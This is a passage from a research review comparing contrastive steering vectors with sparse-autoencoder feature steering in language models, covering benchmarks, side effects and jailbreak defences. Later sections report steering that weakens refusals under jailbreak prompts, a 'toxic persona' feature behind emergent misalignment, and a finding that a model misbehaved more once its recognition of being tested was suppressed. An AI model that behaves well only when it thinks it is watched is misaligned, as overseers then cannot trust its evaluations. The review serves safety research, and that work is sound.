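With w = 1 this is the standard F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most tagged posts and few others. Jørgensen and Hansen instead set

w = [(1 − π₀)/π₀] × [π/(1 − π)]

where π is the share of posts that have the tag and π₀ is 0.001. This weight makes scores comparable between common and rare tags.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 60 of them along with 5 untagged posts. The ordinary F1 score is 120 / (120 + 5 + 40) = 0.73. Here w is about 10, so each false positive counts about ten times as much, and the score falls to 120 / (120 + 50 + 40) = 0.57.

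They scored every pair of feature and tag, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping each feature. For each feature they tried strengths from 100 to 575, with 20 replies per strength, and used cross-validation to choose the strength on some replies and score it on others.

On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored roughly 0.6 on this model, but prompting still did better. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with an amplified alcohol feature answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. The judge scored this reply 1.5. With a China feature amplified, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This reply scored zero because it ignored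 the instruction.

Part of the improvement came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. This may be because "baseball" is simpler to understand than a typical automatic description. But the selected features still steered better than randomly chosen ones when Jørgensen and Hansen gave them their original Neuronpedia labels again, so the procedure found better features as well as better labels.

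In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose a steering strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe tuning the strength separately for each feature as a change from that benchmark. Wu and colleagues used only five instructions to choose each strength. Jørgensen and Hansen's more reliable choice may have helped, but the main differences between the two studies are in the selection of features and concepts.

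The method keeps only the 50 best matches and so leaves out any topic for which the dictionary has no good feature, which limits what the result can show about SAEs in general. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test difference-in-means on their tags, so setting their scores against AxBench's 0.322 would compare results on different concepts. They also could not get good steering from SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding may not carry over to other models.

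The language model judge probably underrated the features slightly. One reply steered with a cavalry feature mentioned a hungry horse, and another steered with a Spain feature contained a comment in Spanish, but the judge gave both zero for concept inclusion. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects of the replies more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence of bias against a particular steering method.

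### One feature against a mean difference

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) directly compares the two methods on reply formats and step-by-step arithmetic rather than topics. In the format tests, only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction, such as to reply in lower case. In the arithmetic tests, only one contained eight worked solutions. The contrastive vector was the mean difference between the paired activations.

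To choose an SAE feature, Xie listed the most active features at the last token of each prompt and removed those that appeared for both positive and negative prompts. For JSON, this removed a feature for API requests and one for general programming concepts, neither of which improved the replies when used for steering. The choice of feature, like the contrastive vector, therefore depended on the negative prompts.

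The table gives accuracy in per cent. The format tests used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and the arithmetic tests used base models. GSM8K and SVAMP are collections of maths word problems. An answer counted as correct only if its last number was right.

| Test | Unsteered | Mean difference | Best SAE feature | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | – | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 ("JSON") |
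| Lower case | 0 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (full instruction) |
| Upper case | 0 | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (full instruction) |
| GSM8K, 2B model | 5.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 16.4 ("Since") |
| GSM8K, 9B model | 22.3 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 53.9 ("First") |
| SVAMP, 9B model | 64.7 | 54.5 | 68.6 | 67.5 ("to") |

Neither method was better overall. The mean difference did much better on JSON, while the SAE feature did better on upper case and in seven of the eight arithmetic comparisons (two models on four problem sets). The two mostly performed about equally on replies in ten languages. The SAE method failed at including a particular word because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction, leaving no good candidate.

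Steering may have affected the arithmetic results more by changing the opening words of answers than by changing the model's reasoning. The mean-difference vector made the 9B model begin its answers with "First", and adding that word to the prompt worked just as well as the vector on GSM8K. The SAE features had nearly the same effect as adding "Since" or "to". Putting eight worked examples in the prompt raised GSM8K accuracy to 69.6 per cent, well above the accuracy with either steering method.

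Xie also had to weaken the steering as each arithmetic answer went on, because a constant strength could make the model repeat "Since" indefinitely. The strength at step t was

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

In one setting, α was 400, ω was 0.5 and k was 3, so the strength was 400 at the first step (t = 0), 50 at t = 2 and about 3 at t = 8. The best value of k differed between problem sets, and Xie reports the SAE's accuracy on GSM8K with k = 3 and on SVAMP with k = 4. Choosing the best setting for each problem set may make the SAE features look somewhat better than one fixed setting would.

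These tests also show that a feature's label is a poor guide to how well it steers. The best feature for upper case had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements, so a search for "upper case" would have missed it. Three features had labels related to JSON, but steering with them gave accuracies of 43.9, 25.6 and 0 per cent.

### What the dispute comes down to

The conflicting scores measure different things. AxBench's main SAE result measures how well features steer when they are chosen by their automatic labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen's measures how well features can steer after a careful search has discarded the poor matches. A well-chosen feature can therefore steer well even if most labelled features do not. It is unknown how often a user with a particular concept in mind would find such a feature.

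Some of the stronger SAE results are not evidence for steering without negative examples, since both Jørgensen and Hansen and Xie needed negative examples to select features. The best evidence for fully non-contrastive SAE steering comes from Arad and colleagues, whose output score requires no labelled text, although their filter dropped some concepts from the average.

Steering with only one feature may be too restrictive. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that selecting features by their statistics is not optimal, and reports that adding features similar to the selected ones improves steering. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses gradients to adjust sparse features while the model runs. It tests steering towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning goals from remembering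 to creating. For "understand", optimised sparse features scored 0.950 on AxBench's scale, compared with 0.907 for optimised dense activations and 0.752 for Contrastive Activation Addition. Most of the gain over Contrastive Activation Addition therefore came from optimisation rather than sparsity.

Settling the dispute between difference-in-means and SAE selection would require a test that starts from concepts users supply and gives both methods the same examples, search over steering strengths, and judge. If the SAE had no usable feature for a concept, SAE selection would have to score zero on it, instead of the concept being left out of the average. The result may matter little to someone who already has positive examples, because a vector trained only on positive examples scored 0.859 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma, compared with 0.546 for filtered SAE features and 0.322 for difference-in-means.

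## Tests on model behaviour, reliability and side effects

A vector that steers toward a topic such as rental services only has to bring that topic into the reply. Reducing sycophancy or social bias is harder, because the model must respond differently to many kinds of question while keeping its knowledge and still refusing harmful requests. An average score can hide failures, so several studies also examine individual inputs and unintended changes in other behaviours.

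### How often contrastive vectors backfire

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the effect of Contrastive Activation Addition on individual questions. The tests used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and 36 sets of two-choice questions, one set per behaviour. For example, a question for the behaviour "preferring immediate rewards" offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the target answer is 10 dollars now. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13, and tested it on 500 other questions.

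The measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For each question,

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

and the effect of steering is m with the vector minus m without it. A negative effect means that steering pushed the model away from the target answer.

Averaged over all the behaviours, steering had the intended effect, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 per cent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 per cent for the least reliable. The measure counts even tiny reversals, so the final answers to many of these questions may not have changed.

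*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already found such reversals across 40 datasets. The two models tested were steerable on similar datasets, so reliability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model.

### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a behaviour can be steered. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences from which it is computed. Suppose two behaviours have two training pairs each:

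| | Difference 1 | Difference 2 | Steering vector | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| Behaviour B | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

All four differences have the same length, about 3.2. For behaviour A, adding the steering vector moves each negative activation most of the way to its positive partner, leaving a distance of 1. For behaviour B, the differences mostly cancel, so adding the vector still leaves a distance of 3. In Braun's data, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

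The other property is how well the steering direction separates the positive and negative activations. Braun projected each activation onto this direction and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

If the two means are 4 apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 4, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 behaviours, higher directional agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger average effects and fewer reversals. Researchers can calculate both measures before steering a model.

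However, raising directional agreement does not necessarily make steering more reliable. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or five worked examples. These additions made the activation differences much more similar in direction, but the resulting vectors worked no better overall. Depending on the prompt type, steering still shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of test questions. Directional agreement is therefore more useful for identifying behaviours that are hard to steer than for making them easier to steer.

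*Where Steering Signals Come From* found a much larger effect from the choice of source text than Braun did, but it scored written replies, while Braun scored answer tokens. A prompt that doesn't affect the choice between A and B might still produce a better vector for open-ended text.

Braun argues that some behaviours are hard to steer because adding one constant vector is too simple an edit. Linear classifiers separated the positive and negative activations almost completely even for these behaviours, but this is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups when there are only 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. Braun did not test sparse features, so it is unknown whether they would backfire less often on these questions.

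Steering can also weaken when the prompt changes. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept each method's strength fixed while they varied the prompts. On a hallucination test with the same Llama 2 model, Contrastive Activation Addition raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.78. Giving the model a different role in the prompt reduced this to 0.67, and rewording the template reduced it to 0.72. Even with the original prompts, a vector from principal component analysis instead lowered the probability to 0.36. Ding and colleagues tested four methods based on ordinary activations and none based on SAEs.

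### Side effects of contrastive vectors

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured many other behaviours. They tested five contrastive methods. For a target behaviour, they report how much of the remaining room for improvement steering used up:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

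Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. The measure for the other behaviours is the square root of the average squared change in score, so gains and losses don't cancel. For example, changes of +0.3 and −0.1 average 0.1 but count as 0.22.

Difference-in-means was consistently effective, but every method had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76 per cent. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 25 per cent to the right and another's 28 per cent to the left, so a side effect found in one model may not occur in another.

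Vectors with no obvious connection to safety can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) attacked three models with jailbreak prompts while steering them with contrastive vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that produced an unsafe reply.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
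|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Vector without the known refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Vector without a learned direction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

One might expect the damage to come from overlap between the steering vector and the direction that controls refusal. But removing the known refusal direction helped only a little. Li and Kasneci therefore learn a direction r of length one and remove it from the steering vector v:

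v* = v − (r · v) r

They then rescale the result to the original length. They train r to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting changes to the intended effect and to refusals of harmless requests.

They conclude that the harmful part of a vector can be separated from the useful part. The evidence for this is less clear than it looks, because the edited vector made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. Some of the improvement must therefore come from strengthening refusal, which the training objective rewards, rather than from removing damage. They also tested only the three behaviours that were easiest to steer, and did not test SAE features.

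### Anthropic's early tests of bias features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early quantitative study of the side effects of steering with SAE features. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Accuracy changed little for any of the 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

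Some features worked as their labels suggested. Raising the strength of the "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent. Others had effects that the labels did not predict, even within the safe range:

- Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent.
- Raising an anti-abortion feature over the same range increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9 per cent.

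The researchers chose the features by the text that activated them, which Arad and colleagues later showed to be a poor guide to how features affect the output. The tests were also limited because accuracy estimates were noisy, with ten sampled answers per question, and because steering changed how Claude processed the user's question as well as its own reply. In a small trial, prompting had off-target effects similar to those of steering with the features, so some of these effects may come from associations in the model that any method would trigger.

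Anthropic did not test contrastive vectors, but *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, later used them against eight kinds of social bias. Vectors tuned on BBQ, a question set Anthropic also used, improved results by an average of 12.8 per cent on BBQ and 8.3 per cent on another bias test, but by only 1 per cent on a third. The two studies used different models and ways of choosing directions, so comparing their percentages does not show which approach reduces bias better.

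### How much capability feature steering costs

Refusal was another early target for steering with SAE features. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that amplifying refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse safe requests more often and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores.

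*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) measured the side effects of steering for a wider range of behaviours. It tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several SAE features. Auto Steer writes examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and optimises the features' levels. It therefore relies on negative examples, even though its directions come from an SAE.

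The researchers requested 14 behaviours, including being humorous, empathetic, authoritative and misleading, while the model answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. A language model rated the behaviour and coherence of each reply out of 5.

| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
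| Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline figures compare Auto Steer with prompting and show a drop of 20 percentage points on the smaller model. Compared with the unsteered model, the drop is 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one.

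The effect on accuracy differed widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. Answers to academic questions are already professional and analytical, so steering toward these qualities changed little. Steering toward "educational and accessible" replies did far more damage, cutting the smaller model's accuracy to 24.7 per cent, about the level of guessing. Part of this loss may come from formatting, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model did not mark it properly.

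These results are consistent with the safe range that Anthropic found. Sprejer and colleagues used only Auto Steer's default strength, and a lower one might have preserved more accuracy while still changing the behaviour. Their figures are a fair estimate of the accuracy lost with the tool's defaults, but not of the smallest loss possible when steering with features. They did not test contrastive vectors on ordinary activations.

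### Both kinds on the same models

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using the same test questions for every method. The targets were concepts from AxBench's concept list, not behaviours such as sycophancy, but the study measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusal and text quality.

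The table covers 50 concepts and shows each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. "Concept" is the gain in how clearly the reply contains the concept. "Relevance" is the loss in how well the reply addresses the instruction, and "fluency" is the loss in fluency. All three use scales from 0 to 2.

| | 2B: concept | 2B: relevance | 2B: fluency | 9B: concept | 9B: relevance | 9B: fluency |
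|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| SAE feature, chosen with examples | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On the smaller model, the label-chosen SAE feature did less damage than difference-in-means but also had less effect. For each point of concept gained, relevance and fluency together fell by 1.7 points with difference-in-means and 1.8 with the SAE feature, which is practically the same. On the larger model, they fell by 1.1 and 2.7 points, so difference-in-means was clearly better. With the principal component, which needs neither negative examples nor an SAE, they fell by about 2.5 points on both models.

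These ratios could change at other steering strengths. They also apply to single features, most of which nobody had checked for their effect on the output. Still, they don't support the idea that sparse features are more precise and so have fewer side effects.

Both methods became more disruptive when Yang and colleagues gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the concept gains hardly changed, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 for difference-in-means and from 0.15 to 0.31 for the label-chosen feature.

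To compare side effects more broadly, the researchers put eleven measures on the same scale and averaged the losses. No method that edited activations had a stronger effect than prompting without a larger average loss. This held for more than 99.8 per cent of a million randomly drawn sets of weights for the measures, and for about 90 per cent when the draw favoured weights concentrated on a few measures. The strongest learned method, A-PSR, which adjusts the steering strength for each token, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points, with losses averaging 12 per cent of each measure's range.

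Some weak edits improved the models' scores. On the smaller Gemma, certain vectors raised MMLU accuracy at low strength, and reversing them removed the gain or lowered accuracy. This suggests that some side effects come from a link between the steered concept and the skill being tested, because general disruption would lower accuracy by a similar amount in both directions.

### How later layers respond to each kind of direction

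A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B compared how strongly each kind of direction affects a model's later layers. It had four steps:

1. Compute contrastive directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, using thirty matched prompts on each side.
2. Take the last token's activation on a new prompt, at layer 2 or 7.
3. Turn this activation gradually toward a contrastive direction, an SAE feature's decoder direction or a random direction, keeping its length constant.
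4. Measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves from its original value.

The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts, so they pointed in ways that real activations vary.

Small turns in a random direction had little effect on the later layer, as if the network were correcting for noise. Contrastive directions produced a strong response after much smaller turns, but most SAE directions behaved like random ones. The pattern held when the researchers added vectors without fixing the length, measured the change in the model's output probabilities, or started from layer 8 of Gemma.

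One interpretation is that contrastive directions, unlike SAE directions, match the variables the network computes with. If so, SAE features would need large steering strengths to have any effect, which might help explain their side effects. But the comparison was uneven. Changing the language of a text affects nearly every later word, while a typical SAE feature represents something much narrower. The researchers also picked features mainly by how active they were on the prompt, not by their effect on the output. A large response also doesn't show that steering worked well, because an edit that scrambles the text would produce one too.

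On Qwen, the response to the Mandarin direction matched its steering effect. At a rotation of about 20 degrees, where the response was near its peak, about 80 per cent of the generated tokens were Mandarin. The researchers did not report a similar check for SAE features.

### How developers have used steering

AI developers also steer models to find out what causes a behaviour. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers built difference-in-means vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, using a model's replies when told to show the trait and when told to avoid it. Steering a model against a trait it had picked up in fine-tuning reduced the trait but also lowered MMLU accuracy. Steering toward the trait during fine-tuning, so that training needed to change the weights less in that direction, limited the trait with a smaller loss of accuracy. Anthropic ran these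 experiments on open models from the Qwen and Llama families, not on Claude.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used sparse features to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers again selected features by comparison, this time between the model before and after such training, and found a "toxic persona" SAE feature that had become more active. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained model behave better.

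Steering has also become part of pre-release safety testing. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic describes suppressing internal representations linked to the model recognising that it is being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour there depended partly on recognising them as tests.

Such experiments can show that a direction influences a behaviour in a particular model, which is often all a developer needs to know. Because the developers used different models, traits and measures of success, the results don't establish whether a contrastive vector would have worked better or worse than a sparse feature. A fair test would build both kinds of direction for the same trait in the same model, adjust their strengths until the trait changed equally, and then compare how much each damaged the model's other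 behaviour.

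## Experiments that combine contrast with sparse features

Several studies of language models combine contrast with sparse features, as VS2++ does for image classifiers. These studies can use the same examples for ordinary and sparse steering, whereas AxBench compared difference-in-means with sparse features chosen by label.

A sparse version of a contrastive vector can differ from the ordinary one in the space where researchers compare the examples and in which features they keep afterwards. Many experiments change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

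### What the sparse space does by itself

Suppose a researcher compares the examples in sparse space and keeps every feature. Let Δᵢ be feature i's average level on the positive examples minus its average level on the negative ones. Decoding all these differences gives

Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ = v − (ē₊ − ē₋)

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, v is the ordinary difference-in-means vector, and ē₊ and ē₋ are the average reconstruction errors on the two sides. Apart from those errors, the result is the vector that the researcher could have computed without an SAE.

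Using the sparse space therefore matters only if the researcher treats some features differently from others. For example, if a warmth feature has direction (1, 0) and Δ = 3, and a length feature has direction (0, 1) and Δ = 6, the full vector is (3, 6). Dropping the length feature leaves (3, 0). Choosing what to drop is harder with ordinary activations, because their individual numbers rarely correspond to single concepts.

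### Amplifying the features that separate the examples

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* calls its method SDCV, for SAE-denoised concept vectors. It has five steps:

1. Record the last token's activation for each positive and negative example, and encode it with an SAE.
2. Score each feature by sᵢ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / (var₊ + var₋), using the means and variances of its levels on the two sides.
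3. Multiply the levels of the k highest-scoring features by a number m, on positive and negative examples alike, and leave the other levels unchanged.
4. Decode the new levels and add back the reconstruction error, which gives a rebuilt activation for each example.
5. Compute difference-in-means, or train a linear classifier, on the rebuilt activations.

With difference-in-means, these steps simplify to

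v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δᵢ dᵢ

where the sum covers only the k chosen features. The method doesn't remove any noise from the vector. It makes the chosen features larger, so everything else becomes a smaller share of the total.

In the warmth example, suppose the warmth feature averages 4 on the positive examples and 1 on the negative ones, with a variance of 1 in each set. Its score is 3/2 = 1.5. The length feature averages 10 and 4, and both variances are 9, so its score is 6/18 = 0.33. With k = 1 and m = 10, the vector (3, 6) becomes (3, 6) + 9 × (3, 0) = (30, 6). This raises the warmth component from half the size of the length component to five times its size.

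However, a consistent difference can score highly even if it is irrelevant. If the positive examples were reliably longer, with a variance of 1, length would score 6/2 = 3, and the method would amplify length and produce (3, 60). The method can reduce noise that varies between examples, but it makes a consistent confound worse.

The score also depends on a feature's scale. Multiplying all of a feature's levels by ten multiplies the difference by ten and the variances by a hundred, so the score falls to a tenth of its value. This favours weakly active features for no obvious reason. Dividing by a standard deviation instead would avoid the problem.

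The researchers tested SDCV on six concepts with 50 prompts each. They defined the success rate as the share of replies that show the target concept with steering minus the share that show it without steering. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, steered at layer 25.

| | Difference-in-means | With SDCV | Linear classifier | With SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
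| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Positive product reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Positive tweets | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

The paper's summary reports improvements of 4 to 16 per cent. These are percentage points, and the table shows a range of 2 to 16, because corrigibility rose only from 28 to 30 with difference-in-means. Each prompt counts for 2 points, so the improvements are one to eight extra replies out of 50. On Gemma 2 2B, the changes ranged from −2 to 14 points, and difference-in-means gained only one point on average.

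SDCV also had more adjustable settings. For each concept on Llama, the researchers tried seven values of k and five of m, while the ordinary vectors had only a steering strength to tune. They don't describe using separate prompts to choose the settings, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of many noisy results.

A test in which they amplified features outside the top k gives better evidence for the selection step. Success usually fell, although in some cases it stayed about the same. This test kept the sparse space and changed only which features they amplified, whereas the main comparison introduced the sparse space and the selection together.

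### Sparse versions of Contrastive Activation Addition

The most direct way to translate Contrastive Activation Addition into sparse space is to keep the features with the largest positive and negative values of Δ, set the rest to zero and decode the result. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*. They keep a feature as positive only if it is active on some positive prompts and no negative ones, and as negative only if the reverse is true. While the model runs, they raise the positive features by a multiple of their average level and set the negative features to zero.

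This rule is simple but fragile, because a single activation on the wrong side disqualifies a feature. Adding examples could therefore leave fewer features to steer with.

He and colleagues compared their method with two ordinary contrastive vectors on Gemma 2 2B at layer 10, using 200 prompts for each goal. Higher is better in every row.

| | Unsteered | Vector from one pair | Contrastive Activation Addition | Sparse version |
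|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 94.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Fairness score | 0.825 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Truthfulness score | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Contrastive Activation Addition without an SAE achieved 83 per cent of the sparse version's improvement in refusal, 95 per cent in fairness and 75 per cent in truthfulness. The difference in refusal was two requests out of 200. The sparse version had a clearer advantage in text quality. The unsteered model averaged 0.78 grammar errors per hundred tokens, compared with 1.18 with Contrastive Activation Addition and 0.95 with the sparse version.

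This comparison changes the space, the selection, and also the edit, because He and colleagues clamp some features to zero instead of only adding a vector. Any of these three changes could explain the better grammar.

### A jailbreak defence in dense and sparse space

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used one set of 2,020 contrast pairs to build defences in both spaces. Each pair contains a harmful request by itself and the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. The dense defence is Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages activations over all the prompt tokens and adds the difference between the plain requests and the jailbreak prompts. The sparse defence works as follows:

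1. Find the tokens of the request in both prompts, and average the SAE's feature levels over those tokens only.
2. Subtract the average for the jailbreak prompt from the average for the plain request.
3. Discard features that differ in more than 95 per cent of pairs, since these probably reflect the format of the prompts. Use a statistical test to discard features that do not shift consistently in one direction.
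4. Rank the remaining features by the size of their median difference divided by its standard deviation.
5. While the model runs, shift the n highest-ranked features by their average difference times the steering strength.

For fixed settings, the last step is the same as adding one precomputed vector. Both defences therefore add a constant vector at the same layer and differ only in how the researchers compute it.

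The table gives safety and utility, both out of 100. Safety is higher when the model gives less help with harmful requests. Utility is the average of MMLU accuracy, instruction following and fluency. Each steering defence uses the safest setting that lowers none of the three utility measures by more than 10 points. The reminder is a line in the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly.

| Safety / utility | No defence | Reminder | Dense steering | Sparse steering |
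|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

Sparse steering was safer than dense steering on all four models, by margins ranging from 0.4 points on the larger Gemma to 13.1 on Qwen. On the larger Gemma, dense steering did better against the kinds of attack used in training. On Llama, the reminder beat both steering methods and did not reduce utility.

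The sparse defence had a larger advantage against attacks that adapt to the model. When Assogba and colleagues allowed losses of up to 25 points on each utility measure, sparse steering raised safety from 17–22 to 34–68, depending on the model, while dense steering reached only 18–48. The sparse defence has two settings, n and the steering strength, so it allows more compromises between safety and utility.

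These scores again reflect both ingredients together, but Assogba and colleagues also tested them separately on Llama, the model with the largest gap between the defences. Comparing whole prompts instead of matching tokens gave a worse compromise between safety and utility, as did ranking features by the size of their differences without the statistical test. With both changes, the method was essentially Contrastive Activation Addition in sparse space, and the model became safe but almost useless. Applying the token matching to the dense vector made that defence ineffective. On this model, neither the sparse space nor the token matching was enough on its own.

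A more accurate SAE did not reliably help either. Assogba and colleagues tried 13 SAEs for the Gemma models and found that neither FVU nor the average number of active features consistently predicted how well the defence worked. They suggest that it matters more whether the dictionary contains directions useful for the task.

### Choosing features by their predicted effect

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, keeps the sparse space and changes the selection. SDCV scores each feature separately, but steering with one feature can also change how active others are. Morise's method takes this into account by working with firing probabilities, where p is the share of target texts on which a feature is active and q is its share on the starting texts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how well the feature distinguishes the two sets:

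j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty in whether the feature is active. The divergence is 0.53 bits for a feature with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and zero when p = q.

The method then builds a steering vector that should bring the firing probabilities close to those of the target texts:

1. Predict how a small push along each decoder direction would change every feature's firing probability, by passing the push back through the SAE's encoder.
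2. Add the feature that would lower the total divergence most, and recalculate the amounts of all the features chosen so far.
3. Skip any feature that would move the activations too far from a broader set of texts, which is meant to keep the output natural.
4. Repeat until the vector contains the required number of features.

In this approximation, the effect of a push on a feature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p now denotes the feature's current firing probability. A feature active half the time therefore responds about 25 times as strongly as one active 1 per cent of the time. SDCV's score has no comparable factor because it describes the examples, not the effect of an edit.

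Morise tested the method by asking a model to write a question about a topic and steering it towards one of seven types of question. For SDCV, the negative examples came from the other six types. The table gives the percentage of 200 replies that a language model classified as the target type. The results are for Gemma 2 9B at layer 31, using each method's best setting among those with a format score of at least 4.9 out of 5.

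| Target question type | Morise's method | SDCV | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80.0 | 78.0 | 97.5 |
| Causes | 100 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Scope | 92.5 | 59.5 | 25.5 |
| Consequences | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Implementation | 100 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Evidence | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.0 |
| Alternatives | 94.0 | 95.5 | 91.0 |
| Average | 94.6 | 88.4 | 82.0 |

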